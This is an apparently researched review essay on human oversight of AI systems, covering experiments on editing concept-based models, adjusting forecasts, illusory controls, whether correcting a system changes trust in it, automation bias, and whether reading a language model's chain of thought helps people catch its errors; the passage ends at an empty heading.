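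In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe two bird pictures each, covering 28 attributes such as beak shape, and to say how likely each possible value was. They then put these answers into a model in place of its own concepts. Some answers corrected the species, but others turned a right identification into a wrong one, even when the program picked the concepts most likely to help. People tended to overstate high probabilities and understate low ones, and sometimes they couldn't see the relevant part of the bird. Because they described the pictures from scratch, the study didn't test whether people can spot mistakes in a model's list of concepts.

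### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested the whole process on 705 people in two experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, after seeing three examples of each. Everyone judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. The model was right on eight of the ten.

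The researchers assigned participants to four groups. The first had no help, the second saw only the model's verdict, and the third also saw the model's six concepts but couldn't change them. The fourth could change the concepts by clicking on them and watch the verdict update. The instructions warned everyone with AI support that the system could make mistakes. The five most accurate people in each group won £5.

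| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Verdict and read-only concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Verdict and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three didn't differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help. Someone who accepted all of the model's verdicts would have scored 80%, about three percentage points less than people who could see and edit the concepts.

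In the fourth group, edits went with better answers only on the sparrows.

| People with editable concepts | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts they edited | 22% | 33% |
| Right concepts they edited | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items they edited | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on other items | 83% | 79% |
| Participants who never edited | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |

The editing rates are low partly because about a third of participants never clicked on a concept. But even the others edited only about 34% of the wrong email concepts and 51% of the wrong sparrow concepts.

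### Why edits went better with sparrows

One of the two reasons Bogani and colleagues give for the difference between the tasks is that the sparrow concepts were clearer. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the concepts in the pictures but only 74% of those in the emails. It is fairly easy to tell whether a bird has a white throat, but reasonable people can disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", and it is hard to make a reliable correction when there is no clear right answer.

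The other reason is that most people have dealt with suspicious emails, but few can tell these two sparrows apart. Participants gave their answers the highest confidence rating for 25% of the emails and only 12% of the birds. Someone who is certain that an email is fraudulent has little reason to study the model's concepts.

A third possible explanation, based on the researchers' supplementary figures, may matter as much. Even perfect corrections would barely have improved the email model, which classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly with its own concepts and 93% with the true ones. With the true concepts, the sparrow model's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100%. It also had more concepts to fix, getting nearly four in ten wrong on the test pictures, compared with about one in ten for the email model on the test emails.

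The 100% figure needs some caution. The dataset gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, and the researchers chose six that differed between the two species, so any one true label is enough to identify the bird. For the experiment, they used only pictures that showed the relevant parts of the bird, and they checked the labels by hand.

Some participants may also have given the model wrong values even when they applied the on-screen concept names correctly, because the researchers had renamed several concepts to make them easier to understand. The model learned "crested head" from labels for a brown crown (the top of a bird's head), but the instructions told participants to look for a small tuft of feathers. It learned "update notification" from labels for "curiosity".

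### Editable or read-only?

The fairest test of editing compares the two groups that saw the concepts, since those groups differed only in whether they could edit them. Both groups were 83% accurate on the emails, and on the sparrows accuracy was 82% with read-only concepts and 83% with editable ones. The experiments give good evidence that AI support helps, but little evidence that making the concepts editable helps the average user further.

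Oversight matters most when the model is wrong. On emails the model got wrong, people with read-only concepts were right 68% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the verdict (55%). People with editable concepts scored between the two groups and didn't differ significantly from either.

The pattern was different on the sparrows. When the model was wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time. The other figures, inferred from the overall results, are about 50% for people with read-only concepts, 55% for those shown only the verdict and 70% for those with no help. None of these differences was significant, and each participant saw only two pictures that the model got wrong. Still, the figures are what one would expect if some people abandoned a correct judgement because the model disagreed, and editing only partly prevented this.

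Editing may also stop people from rejecting correct answers. In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues looked at sparrows that the model had classified correctly despite misreading some concepts. People who could only read the concepts tended to reject the classification more often as the number of misread concepts rose, while people who could edit them did not. Perhaps those who could edit fixed the mistake, saw that the classification stayed the same, and concluded that the mistake hadn't mattered. The difference between the groups was only just significant, and neither group's trend was clear on its own.

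The researchers' case for editing rests mainly on the people who used it. Excluding the 30 participants who never edited a sparrow concept raised the editable group's accuracy from 83% to 86%. This was significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the verdict, but not significantly higher than the 82% accuracy of people with read-only concepts.

However, participants chose whether to edit. The 30 who didn't scored only about 77%, and they may have been less interested. The other groups must have included similar people, but there was no way to identify and exclude them. The comparison is therefore between the keener members of one group and everyone in another.

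Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the result, but they doubt that it explains everything, because dropping the non-editors made no comparable difference on the emails. Their own tables weaken this argument. Compared with no help, editable concepts multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.65 on the emails, and by 2.04 without the non-editors. On the sparrows, the figure rose from 1.98 to 2.69, which is only a modestly larger increase.

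Comparing each person's edited and unedited pictures is more convincing. Among people who edited at least once, the odds of classifying a sparrow correctly were nearly three times as high on the pictures they edited as on those they didn't. The analysis adjusted for some people being more accurate and some pictures being easier. It couldn't adjust for attention, and people may have edited the pictures they examined most closely.

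The sparrow results are also harder to interpret because the researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group with no help and only 9 in the group with editable concepts. The unaided people who remained were probably unusually attentive, which would make AI support look less useful than it was.

Overall trust scores didn't differ significantly between the supported groups in either experiment. However, compared with people who saw only the verdict, those who had edited the system's reasoning agreed less that the system could outperform a novice.

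### Dermatologists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller experiments. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten. All participants could change the concepts with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the model.

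In the second, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some players had an accurate model, which chose the best move for 98.9% of test hands. Others had a less accurate one, which chose the best move for only 81.3% because it had been trained on aces and sevens with a different design. There were eight groups of 13, and half of the players could edit the concepts.

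In both experiments, edits often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answers. The dermatologists' edits mostly improved the concepts or left them about as accurate as before, but after one to three edits the model's diagnoses were no better overall. One reason is that few edits changed the model's answer. Only 14 of the dermatologists' 93 edits changed the diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 changed the suggested move. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models didn't weigh the concepts as people do.

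The blackjack results also depended on the model. Edits improved the worse model's suggestions or left them as good as before, but they made the accurate model's suggestions worse. The accurate model already had 99.8% of its concepts right on the test hands, so almost any lasting change would be a mistake. Many edits weren't meant as corrections, and players with the accurate model mostly seemed to be moving the sliders to see what would happen.

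Editing made no clear difference to people's final decisions, which are what matter for oversight. Dermatologists who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Players who edited weren't significantly more accurate than other players. The most accurate group, at 91%, had the accurate model and could read its concepts but not edit them.

### Does more agreement mean overtrust?

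Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a proxy for trust, and the two experiments gave opposite results. The dermatologists agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they edited something and 82% of the cases where they didn't. Since the model was right 70% of the time, the researchers concluded that editing had helped the dermatologists calibrate their trust, and that they trusted the model too much when they didn't edit.

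It is at least as likely that the dermatologists edited because they already disagreed. An overall rate of agreement also doesn't show that they agreed in the right cases. The numbers are very small, with seven dermatologists making edits in 32 of the 120 cases.

The players chose a move the model had suggested 87% of the time when they edited and 77% of the time when they didn't. Furby and colleagues took the higher agreement as a sign that editing can lead to overtrust, because only players with the worse model seemed to become more accurate.

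The 87% is hard to interpret because it counts a match with either the original suggestion or a revised one, which gives the model more than one chance to match the player's decision. Agreement with the original suggestion was 77% whether or not the player edited. Agreement with the final suggestion was higher, at 83%, but the player's edits had helped produce that suggestion. A player who already wants to stand can move the sliders until the model suggests standing, and this counts as agreement even though the model didn't change the player's decision.

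Overtrust explains the results for the accurate model especially poorly. A player who always followed its original advice would almost always have made the best move, so these players would have done better to trust it more. The greater concern is that players may have followed suggestions that their own edits had made worse. That would clearly be overreliance, but the agreement figures don't show how often it happened. Only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so, on just 60 moves.

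Bogani and colleagues also object that the sliders let people give intermediate values to concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. They add that the experiment with dermatologists can't separate the effect of editing from the effect of seeing the concepts, because every dermatologist could edit.

### Who benefits from editing?

Bogani and colleagues conclude that editing is most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are clear, and people are willing to use the controls. The first two conditions are hard to separate, because the sparrow task was less familiar than the email task and its concepts were also clearer.

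Furby and colleagues' results are consistent with the first condition, since the dermatologists knew their task well and editing didn't measurably help them. The blackjack results suggest that clear concepts aren't enough. The total of a hand of cards is a very clear concept, yet editing showed signs of helping only with the worse model, which had more errors to correct.

People who don't know a task have the most to gain from a model they can correct, but they are also the least able to tell whether its new answer is right. Furby and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists treated the model as a second opinion, while players who were unsure of the best move may have followed its advice.

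Getting people to edit was a practical problem in all four experiments. About 35% of Bogani and colleagues' participants, five of the 12 dermatologists and 29 of the 52 players never made an edit. Bogani and colleagues had asked people to fix any concepts they disagreed with, even when they accepted the verdict. People at work, with less time and no such request, might edit even less.

People may edit less because they have learned to leave correct concepts alone, not because they have lost interest. Furby and colleagues found that edits generally became rarer with experience, but blackjack players kept making about two edits per hand when the model had misread the cards. An interface that required everyone to edit would lose this selectivity. It would also bring in people who had chosen not to take part, and the good results on edited sparrows don't show how well they would do, because those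 results come from volunteers.

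## Does correcting a system raise or lower trust in it?

Being able to change what a system does may reassure people and lead them to trust it more than if they could only watch. But fixing a system's mistakes may also make those mistakes hard to forget, which would lower trust. Either effect could harm oversight, because users may accept wrong answers if they feel too reassured, or reject right ones if they mainly remember the mistakes.

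Researchers have reported both effects, but several of the best-known results shrank or disappeared in later experiments.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than they do, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people a little control over the algorithm would reduce this aversion. Participants read nine facts about each of 20 high-school students and estimated the student's percentile on a maths test. A statistical model could make the estimates for them, but they knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

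Most participants had to decide in advance whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on their own. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

| Changes people could make | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
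| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on every forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on every forecast | – | 68% |

People were much more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. People who could change each forecast by at most 2 percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could change it by up to 10. Even perfect use of the 2-percentile limit would only have cut the average error from 17.5 to about 15.5, and people with this limit moved the forecasts by just 1.3 percentiles on average.

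These results measure reliance. In both experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in the model, and found no notable differences between the groups. So people may have been willing to use a model they still doubted, as long as they could step in when it looked wrong. The effect isn't specific to algorithms, since the chance to adjust another person's forecasts also raised the share of people who chose them, from 21% to 41%.

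In a third experiment, with 818 people, half the participants had to use the model's forecasts for ten students unchanged. The others could adjust the forecasts, either freely or by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could make adjustments were more satisfied with the process, but not significantly more confident that it had performed well.

Participants then learned how large their errors had been and chose a forecasting method for ten more students. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of the others. Those who could adjust forecasts also thought more highly of the model relative to themselves.

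Adjusting the forecasts may have raised trust in the model, but it may also have lowered people's confidence in themselves. Only the people who could adjust the forecasts had received a score that reflected their own judgement. The others had made no forecasts, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to the difference between the groups.

Greater reliance helped in this task because the model's forecasts were more accurate than people's own. In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. The adjustments themselves did little good, and in the first round people who could adjust the forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than people who could not change them. The option to adjust was useful because it persuaded people to use the model. If the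 model had been less accurate than its users, the same willingness to use it would have been overreliance.

### Can people feel in control without being in control?

A 2-percentile adjustment gives people very little power over a forecast, so its appeal may come from the feeling of control. The best-known work on this feeling, psychologist Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the odds justify. Langer predicted that people would feel too confident in a game of chance if it had features of a game of skill, such as choice or active involvement.

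*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes an experiment by Langer in which 53 office workers bought lottery tickets for $1. Some chose their ticket, and others received one from the experimenter. When Langer later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

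In the other experiment, some people learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, while others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Learning the numbers gradually resembles editing more than choosing a ticket does, because an editor also becomes involved in a result step by step.

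People who chose their ticket may have asked a high price for reasons other than expecting to win. The tickets had pictures of football players on them, so people may have liked the player they chose, or imagined how much they would regret selling a winning ticket. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) therefore asked people more directly about their chances, in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people who picked their own lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and people with random numbers rated theirs at 5.45. The first nine experiments found no effect of choice.

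In some of the later experiments, people who chose rated their option as more likely to win, but they had believed this before they chose. Suppose 30 people in every 100 think the middle of three tickets is lucky. If everyone can choose, all 30 will take a middle ticket. If the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only about 10 of them will get one. More of the choosers will think they hold a lucky ticket, although choosing has changed nobody's mind. Studies of voluntary editing have a similar problem.

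Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. They told participants that one of three boxes contained a dollar and that each box was equally likely to contain it. Even so, 22.0% of the people who chose a box gave the boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those who received a box at random. The statistical analysis favoured choosing having no effect.

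These experiments tested only choice, so they don't settle whether deeper involvement has an effect. Clark and Wohl argue that choice is one of many things that can strengthen a belief that a game involves more than chance. They also describe a study of people with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can bring on intense anxiety. Patients panicked less if they had a dial they thought could reduce the gas, although the dial did nothing. Believing they could intervene calmed them, and an edit button might similarly reassure someone who never checks whether it works.

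### Controls that do nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that supposedly filtered a Twitter feed by popularity but actually shuffled the posts. People with the slider were about one point more satisfied with their feed, on a seven-point scale, than people without one. When posts didn't match the setting, users easily found reasons why they belonged there.

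Vaccaro later helped test this result on a larger sample. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 people from across the United States browse a feed for a minute with no slider, a working slider or a fake one. The largest estimated difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 of a point on the same seven-point scale. A follow-up with Twitter users also found only small differences.

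Part of the reason is that only 28% of the people with the fake slider touched it. Among those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control was 12%, compared with 8% for people without the slider. Simply having the slider on the screen didn't make people more satisfied, and neither did clicking a button that only swapped the first two conversations. Hsu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who used the slider expected it to improve the feed.

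They also suggest why the original effect was much larger. In 2018, participants saw only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider had the real benefit of giving them something new to read, even though it didn't filter by popularity. In the later study, everyone could see more posts by scrolling.

Both studies measured satisfaction with a feed, and someone can enjoy a feed without believing the software is reliable. They show that a fake control can please people a little, but they don't show that it makes people trust wrong answers.

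### Correcting a face detector

The evidence that corrections lower trust comes mainly from one research group. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Everyone looked at 90 pictures in three rounds and said whether the system had got each one right. Half the groups also had to correct its mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told these people that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

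The researchers simulated the system by drawing the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 of the 90 pictures. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

The researchers expected the effect on trust to depend on whether the system seemed to respond to corrections. Earlier studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader more if the leader considers their views, and less if the leader asks for their views and then ignores them. So people who corrected the system and saw it improve should have trusted it more.

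Instead, people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate than people who didn't, regardless of how its accuracy changed. When accuracy improved, they were more likely to believe that the system was using their corrections than when accuracy stayed the same, but their trust was still lower. The effects were fairly small. Whether people made corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust and 3.5% of the variation in the errors of their accuracy estimates.

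Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting the mistakes made them more memorable. This may be because participants could approve a correct picture quickly but had to stop and fix a wrong one. They may also have found the corrections annoying. Both groups judged whether each picture was right, so noticing the errors can't explain the difference between them. The difference must come from fixing the errors or from what the researchers had told participants about their corrections.

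Lower trust doesn't necessarily make oversight safer. In one case the researchers mention, train operators distrusted their automatic alarms and switched them off, and accidents increased.

### Repeating the face experiment

In the 2020 experiment, the people who corrected the system were also told that it would learn, so the effects of correcting it and of believing that it learns couldn't be separated. Honeycutt and colleagues separated them in the first of their three experiments from 2026. Some of the 107 participants corrected the boxes, and others only marked each picture as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the system would learn from their responses and the rest that their responses would go to researchers. The system's accuracy was always 80%.

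According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer, whether or not the system improved. The 2026 experiment doesn't support this, since its analysis found no significant effect of feedback type on trust or estimated accuracy. The system also never improved in that experiment, so the part of the claim about improving systems can only come from the 2020 experiment.

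The only significant difference was in how people thought the system had changed over the three rounds. Those who corrected the boxes rated the change more negatively than those who only marked the pictures, but the difference barely reached significance. In an experiment of this size, the test statistic F had to be above about 3.93 to count as significant. It was 3.95 for perceived change and 3.71 for estimated accuracy. These values are so close that it would be a mistake to treat the first as a discovery and the second as proof of no effect.

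The pattern also differs from the one in 2020, when corrections affected trust and estimated accuracy but not perceived change. This difference is especially surprising because two of the four groups in the 2026 analysis were people from the 2020 experiment. The overlap also means that the 2026 analysis is only partly a new test.

The later experiment, however, had only 107 people. If corrections affect trust as much as they seemed to in 2020, an experiment of that size would miss the effect about one time in three. Together, the two experiments suggest that correcting obvious mistakes may lower trust slightly, but they don't establish it.

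In the 2026 experiment, people who were told that the system was learning tended to believe this, but they didn't trust the system significantly more than other participants did, or think it was more accurate. Believing that their work was improving the system seems to have done little to reassure them.

### Correcting the reasons for a classification

Boxes around faces are the system's answer, so correcting them isn't editing its reasoning. The other two experiments from 2026 come closer to that. They used the textbook classifier, which highlighted the five words that had counted most. Honeycutt and colleagues compared three groups:

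- One group reviewed the results, and the researchers told them nothing about the system learning.
- One corrected wrong classifications and rated how relevant the highlighted words were.
- One did this and also changed which words were highlighted.

The researchers told both groups that made corrections that the system would learn from their input, but it never did. The participants were online workers in the first text experiment and computing students in the second.

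| | Faces | Text, online workers | Text, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of feedback type on perceived change | More negative with corrections | Not reported | Not reported |
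| Estimated accuracy by the last round, all groups together | Lower | Higher | Higher |

Editing the highlighted words had no significant effect on trust in either text experiment. Editing also cannot have caused the mistaken belief that the classifier was getting better, because people who had given no feedback and had no reason to think the system was learning believed it too.

The order of the passages may have caused the rise in estimated accuracy, because every online worker saw them in the same order. The researchers varied the order for the students, and the rise was smaller but still significant. They suggest that people gradually came to accept the classifier's way of reasoning as they saw more of it. If so, seeing explanations may have raised people's opinion of the system whether or not they could edit them.

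A user's estimate of a system's accuracy can rise without the user overtrusting it. If a system is right 80% of the time, a user who first estimates its accuracy at 60% and later at 75% is wrong to think it has improved, but the later estimate is closer to the truth.

In 2020, Smith-Renner and colleagues similarly found that participants expected the model to correct itself whether or not they had given feedback or seen explanations. But when the model was poor, participants found it frustrating to see explanations without being able to give feedback. An edit button may therefore relieve frustration without being the reason people expect the system to improve.

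### Does it matter whether there is a right answer?

Honeycutt and colleagues think the face and text experiments had different results because only objective corrections lower trust. A face is either in a box or it isn't, so a user who corrects the box is fixing a plain failure. The choice of the five most important words in a passage is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching the system to think as the user does.

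Their own text experiments can help check this. People who corrected only the classifications were fixing objective mistakes, since every passage came from either a history book or a computing book. So they should have trusted the system less than people who gave no feedback, but the researchers found no significant differences in trust between the groups.

Perhaps changing a label was too easy to lower trust the way redrawing a box did. If so, the effort of correcting lowers trust, and a subjective correction that took a lot of work could lower it too.

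The tasks also differed in other ways. Only the text classifier explained its answers, and participants saw 90 pictures but only 45 passages. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly and that the explanations may have contributed to the difference. The difference itself may be small, because correcting the faces had only one barely significant effect in the 2026 experiment.

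The forecasting experiments are also hard to reconcile with this theory. A student's test result is an objective fact, yet people who could adjust the forecasts ended up with a higher opinion of the model relative to themselves. One reason may be that they couldn't see which forecasts were wrong as they adjusted them. Someone who deletes a box around a lamp knows that the system was wrong, but someone who moves a forecast from the 60th percentile to the 65th doesn't know whether the change made it more accurate.

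This suggests that corrections lower trust when people can see the mistakes they are fixing, but correcting the textbook passages had no clear effect on trust even though their mistakes were also easy to see. Another difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues let people decide whether to make changes, while Honeycutt and colleagues required feedback from everyone who could give it, and people may resent having to make corrections more than they resent the errors.

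To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to keep the task the same and vary one at a time. For example, they could have people correct the same wrong classifications with one click or by marking every misleading word, and make the corrections optional or required.

The evidence so far suggests that editing has no large or consistent effect on trust scores, which fits the earlier results for editable concepts and plans. Experiments of this size could miss a small effect in either direction.

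### Correcting chatbots in everyday use

In all these experiments, people briefly used an unfamiliar system. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people who already used chatbots, two-thirds of them daily. Most were students, and many worked or studied in computing or engineering. Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about trust, satisfaction, control and four ways of overseeing a chatbot.

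The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Statement about | Satisfaction | Feeling of control | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-checking information before acting on it | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Asking for a better or shorter answer | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Feeling comfortable telling the chatbot it is wrong | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Wanting to approve automatic actions | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

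Correction was therefore more strongly linked than checking to both satisfaction and the feeling of control. The links were modest, though, and comfort with correcting a chatbot accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the feeling of control. The link with trust was even weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant when Pyae used a rank-based method.

The survey can't show that correcting a chatbot makes people happier with it, because people who already like a chatbot may feel more comfortable telling it that it is wrong. The survey also measured how comfortable people felt correcting the chatbot, not how often they did so or whether the correction worked, and it used only one statement per topic, which is a crude measure.

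Users rated their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5 on average, but their feeling of control at only 3.3. When Pyae asked how chatbots should learn from corrections, some people wanted them to remember a correction and not repeat the mistake.

Others were wary of a chatbot that gave in too easily. One wrote that "it's a bit suspicious when the chatbot starts apologizing when I complain". This suspicion is sensible if the chatbot would have accepted a wrong correction just as readily.

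The survey shows no sign that people who felt more comfortable correcting a chatbot checked its answers less, as might be expected if correcting it made them complacent. Pyae doesn't report how closely correction and checking were related, but the reliability of the four-item scale implies an average correlation of roughly 0.35 between the items, so people who did one tended to do the others. However, people were reporting their own habits, and someone who always double-checks may still overlook a mistake.

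## Can people spot errors by reading a language model's reasoning?

People have to notice a wrong step in a chain of thought before they can correct it, but they often check less when a machine does part of the work. Psychologists studied this problem in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. More recent experiments have tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can read a language model's reasoning, but participants could not change the reasoning in any of them.

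### What people miss when a machine is helping

Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem that an automated aid didn't report, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong instruction even though other information contradicts it.

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that measured both. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students kept a target centred with a joystick while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka's team told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always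 right.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events that the aid failed to announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | – |
| Responded correctly, all events | 89% | 84% |

The aid improved people's performance overall but made them much worse when they needed to catch its mistakes. An average score can therefore rise while oversight gets worse.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. On average, then, they relied on the aid too much without overtrusting it. Still, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, while those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more.

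Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics: blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Language models can have the same effect. *The unintended negative consequences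 of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

### Do warnings and responsibility help?

In a second experiment, Skitka's team tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students who learned about omission and commission errors in training followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Those who were only told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.3. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did working with a partner. None of the remedies reduced omission errors.

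This difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. When the aid gives no instruction, they have to keep watching everything, and in the simulator the joystick took up most of their attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concludes that people become complacent about automation when several tasks compete for their attention.

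Giving people responsibility seems to reduce automation bias more than having them work with someone else. *Check the box!* summarises earlier flight-simulator studies in which people showed less of this bias when they were responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Skitka suggests that people may follow wrong instructions because they don't look at the other instruments, or because they look but give more weight to the aid. A visible chain of thought could help with the first problem by giving the user something to check. It might make the second problem worse, because the chain is usually an argument for the model's answer. The students also had gauges that were always right, whereas a chain of thought comes from the same model as the answer. To check it, the reader needs some knowledge of the subject or another source.

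### When readers can't solve the problem themselves

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose readers who would struggle to check the answers, giving 125 people who had finished high school maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

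One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
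| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% | 54% |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 42% | 60% |
| Summary of the chain | 66% | 51% | 44% | 56% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The figures fit this conclusion only for one-sided explanations, which went with higher acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People who read the full chain accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones.

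The paper also reports that chains of thought and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answers. Palod and colleagues attribute this, in a footnote, to that group's limited knowledge of the subject. Every group had limited knowledge, however, so the simpler reading is that all four kinds of explanation helped a little.

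The evidence is strongest for the improvement with the full chain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so the rise from 60% to 75% with the full chain is probably more than chance, but the fall from 54% to 47% with two-sided arguments could easily be chance. The sensitivity measure d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.16 for people who saw only the answer, 0.57 for those who read the full chain, and 0.54 for those who read both sides. Two-sided arguments may make people more cautious, but they were no better than the full chain at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

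Even the better groups were right only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A 54% acceptance rate for wrong answers is also far too high for useful oversight.

The effect of the chain depended on what people already knew. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 47% of judgements were right when they saw only the answer and 59% when they saw the full chain. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% and 64%. The second comparison involves fewer judgements, so it only weakly suggests that reading the chain can distract people who would do better without it.

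People's opinions of the reasoning were a poor guide to its value. They found the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the full chain 57% of the time. When they found the chain helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right in 56% of their judgements. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and were right in 67%. People rated the chain after judging the answer, so they may have called it helpful because it supported what they had decided. These figures therefore don't show that helpful chains cause bad judgement.

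*LLM4Trust* (2026), which uses language models for trust evaluation, reports a much larger benefit. In a small test, 20 volunteers answered 12 trust-evaluation questions with and without the model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. This is good evidence that a model's reasoning can help people reach better answers, but weaker evidence that people can catch its mistakes, because they can also improve by following explanations that are usually right.

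### When readers could do better than the model

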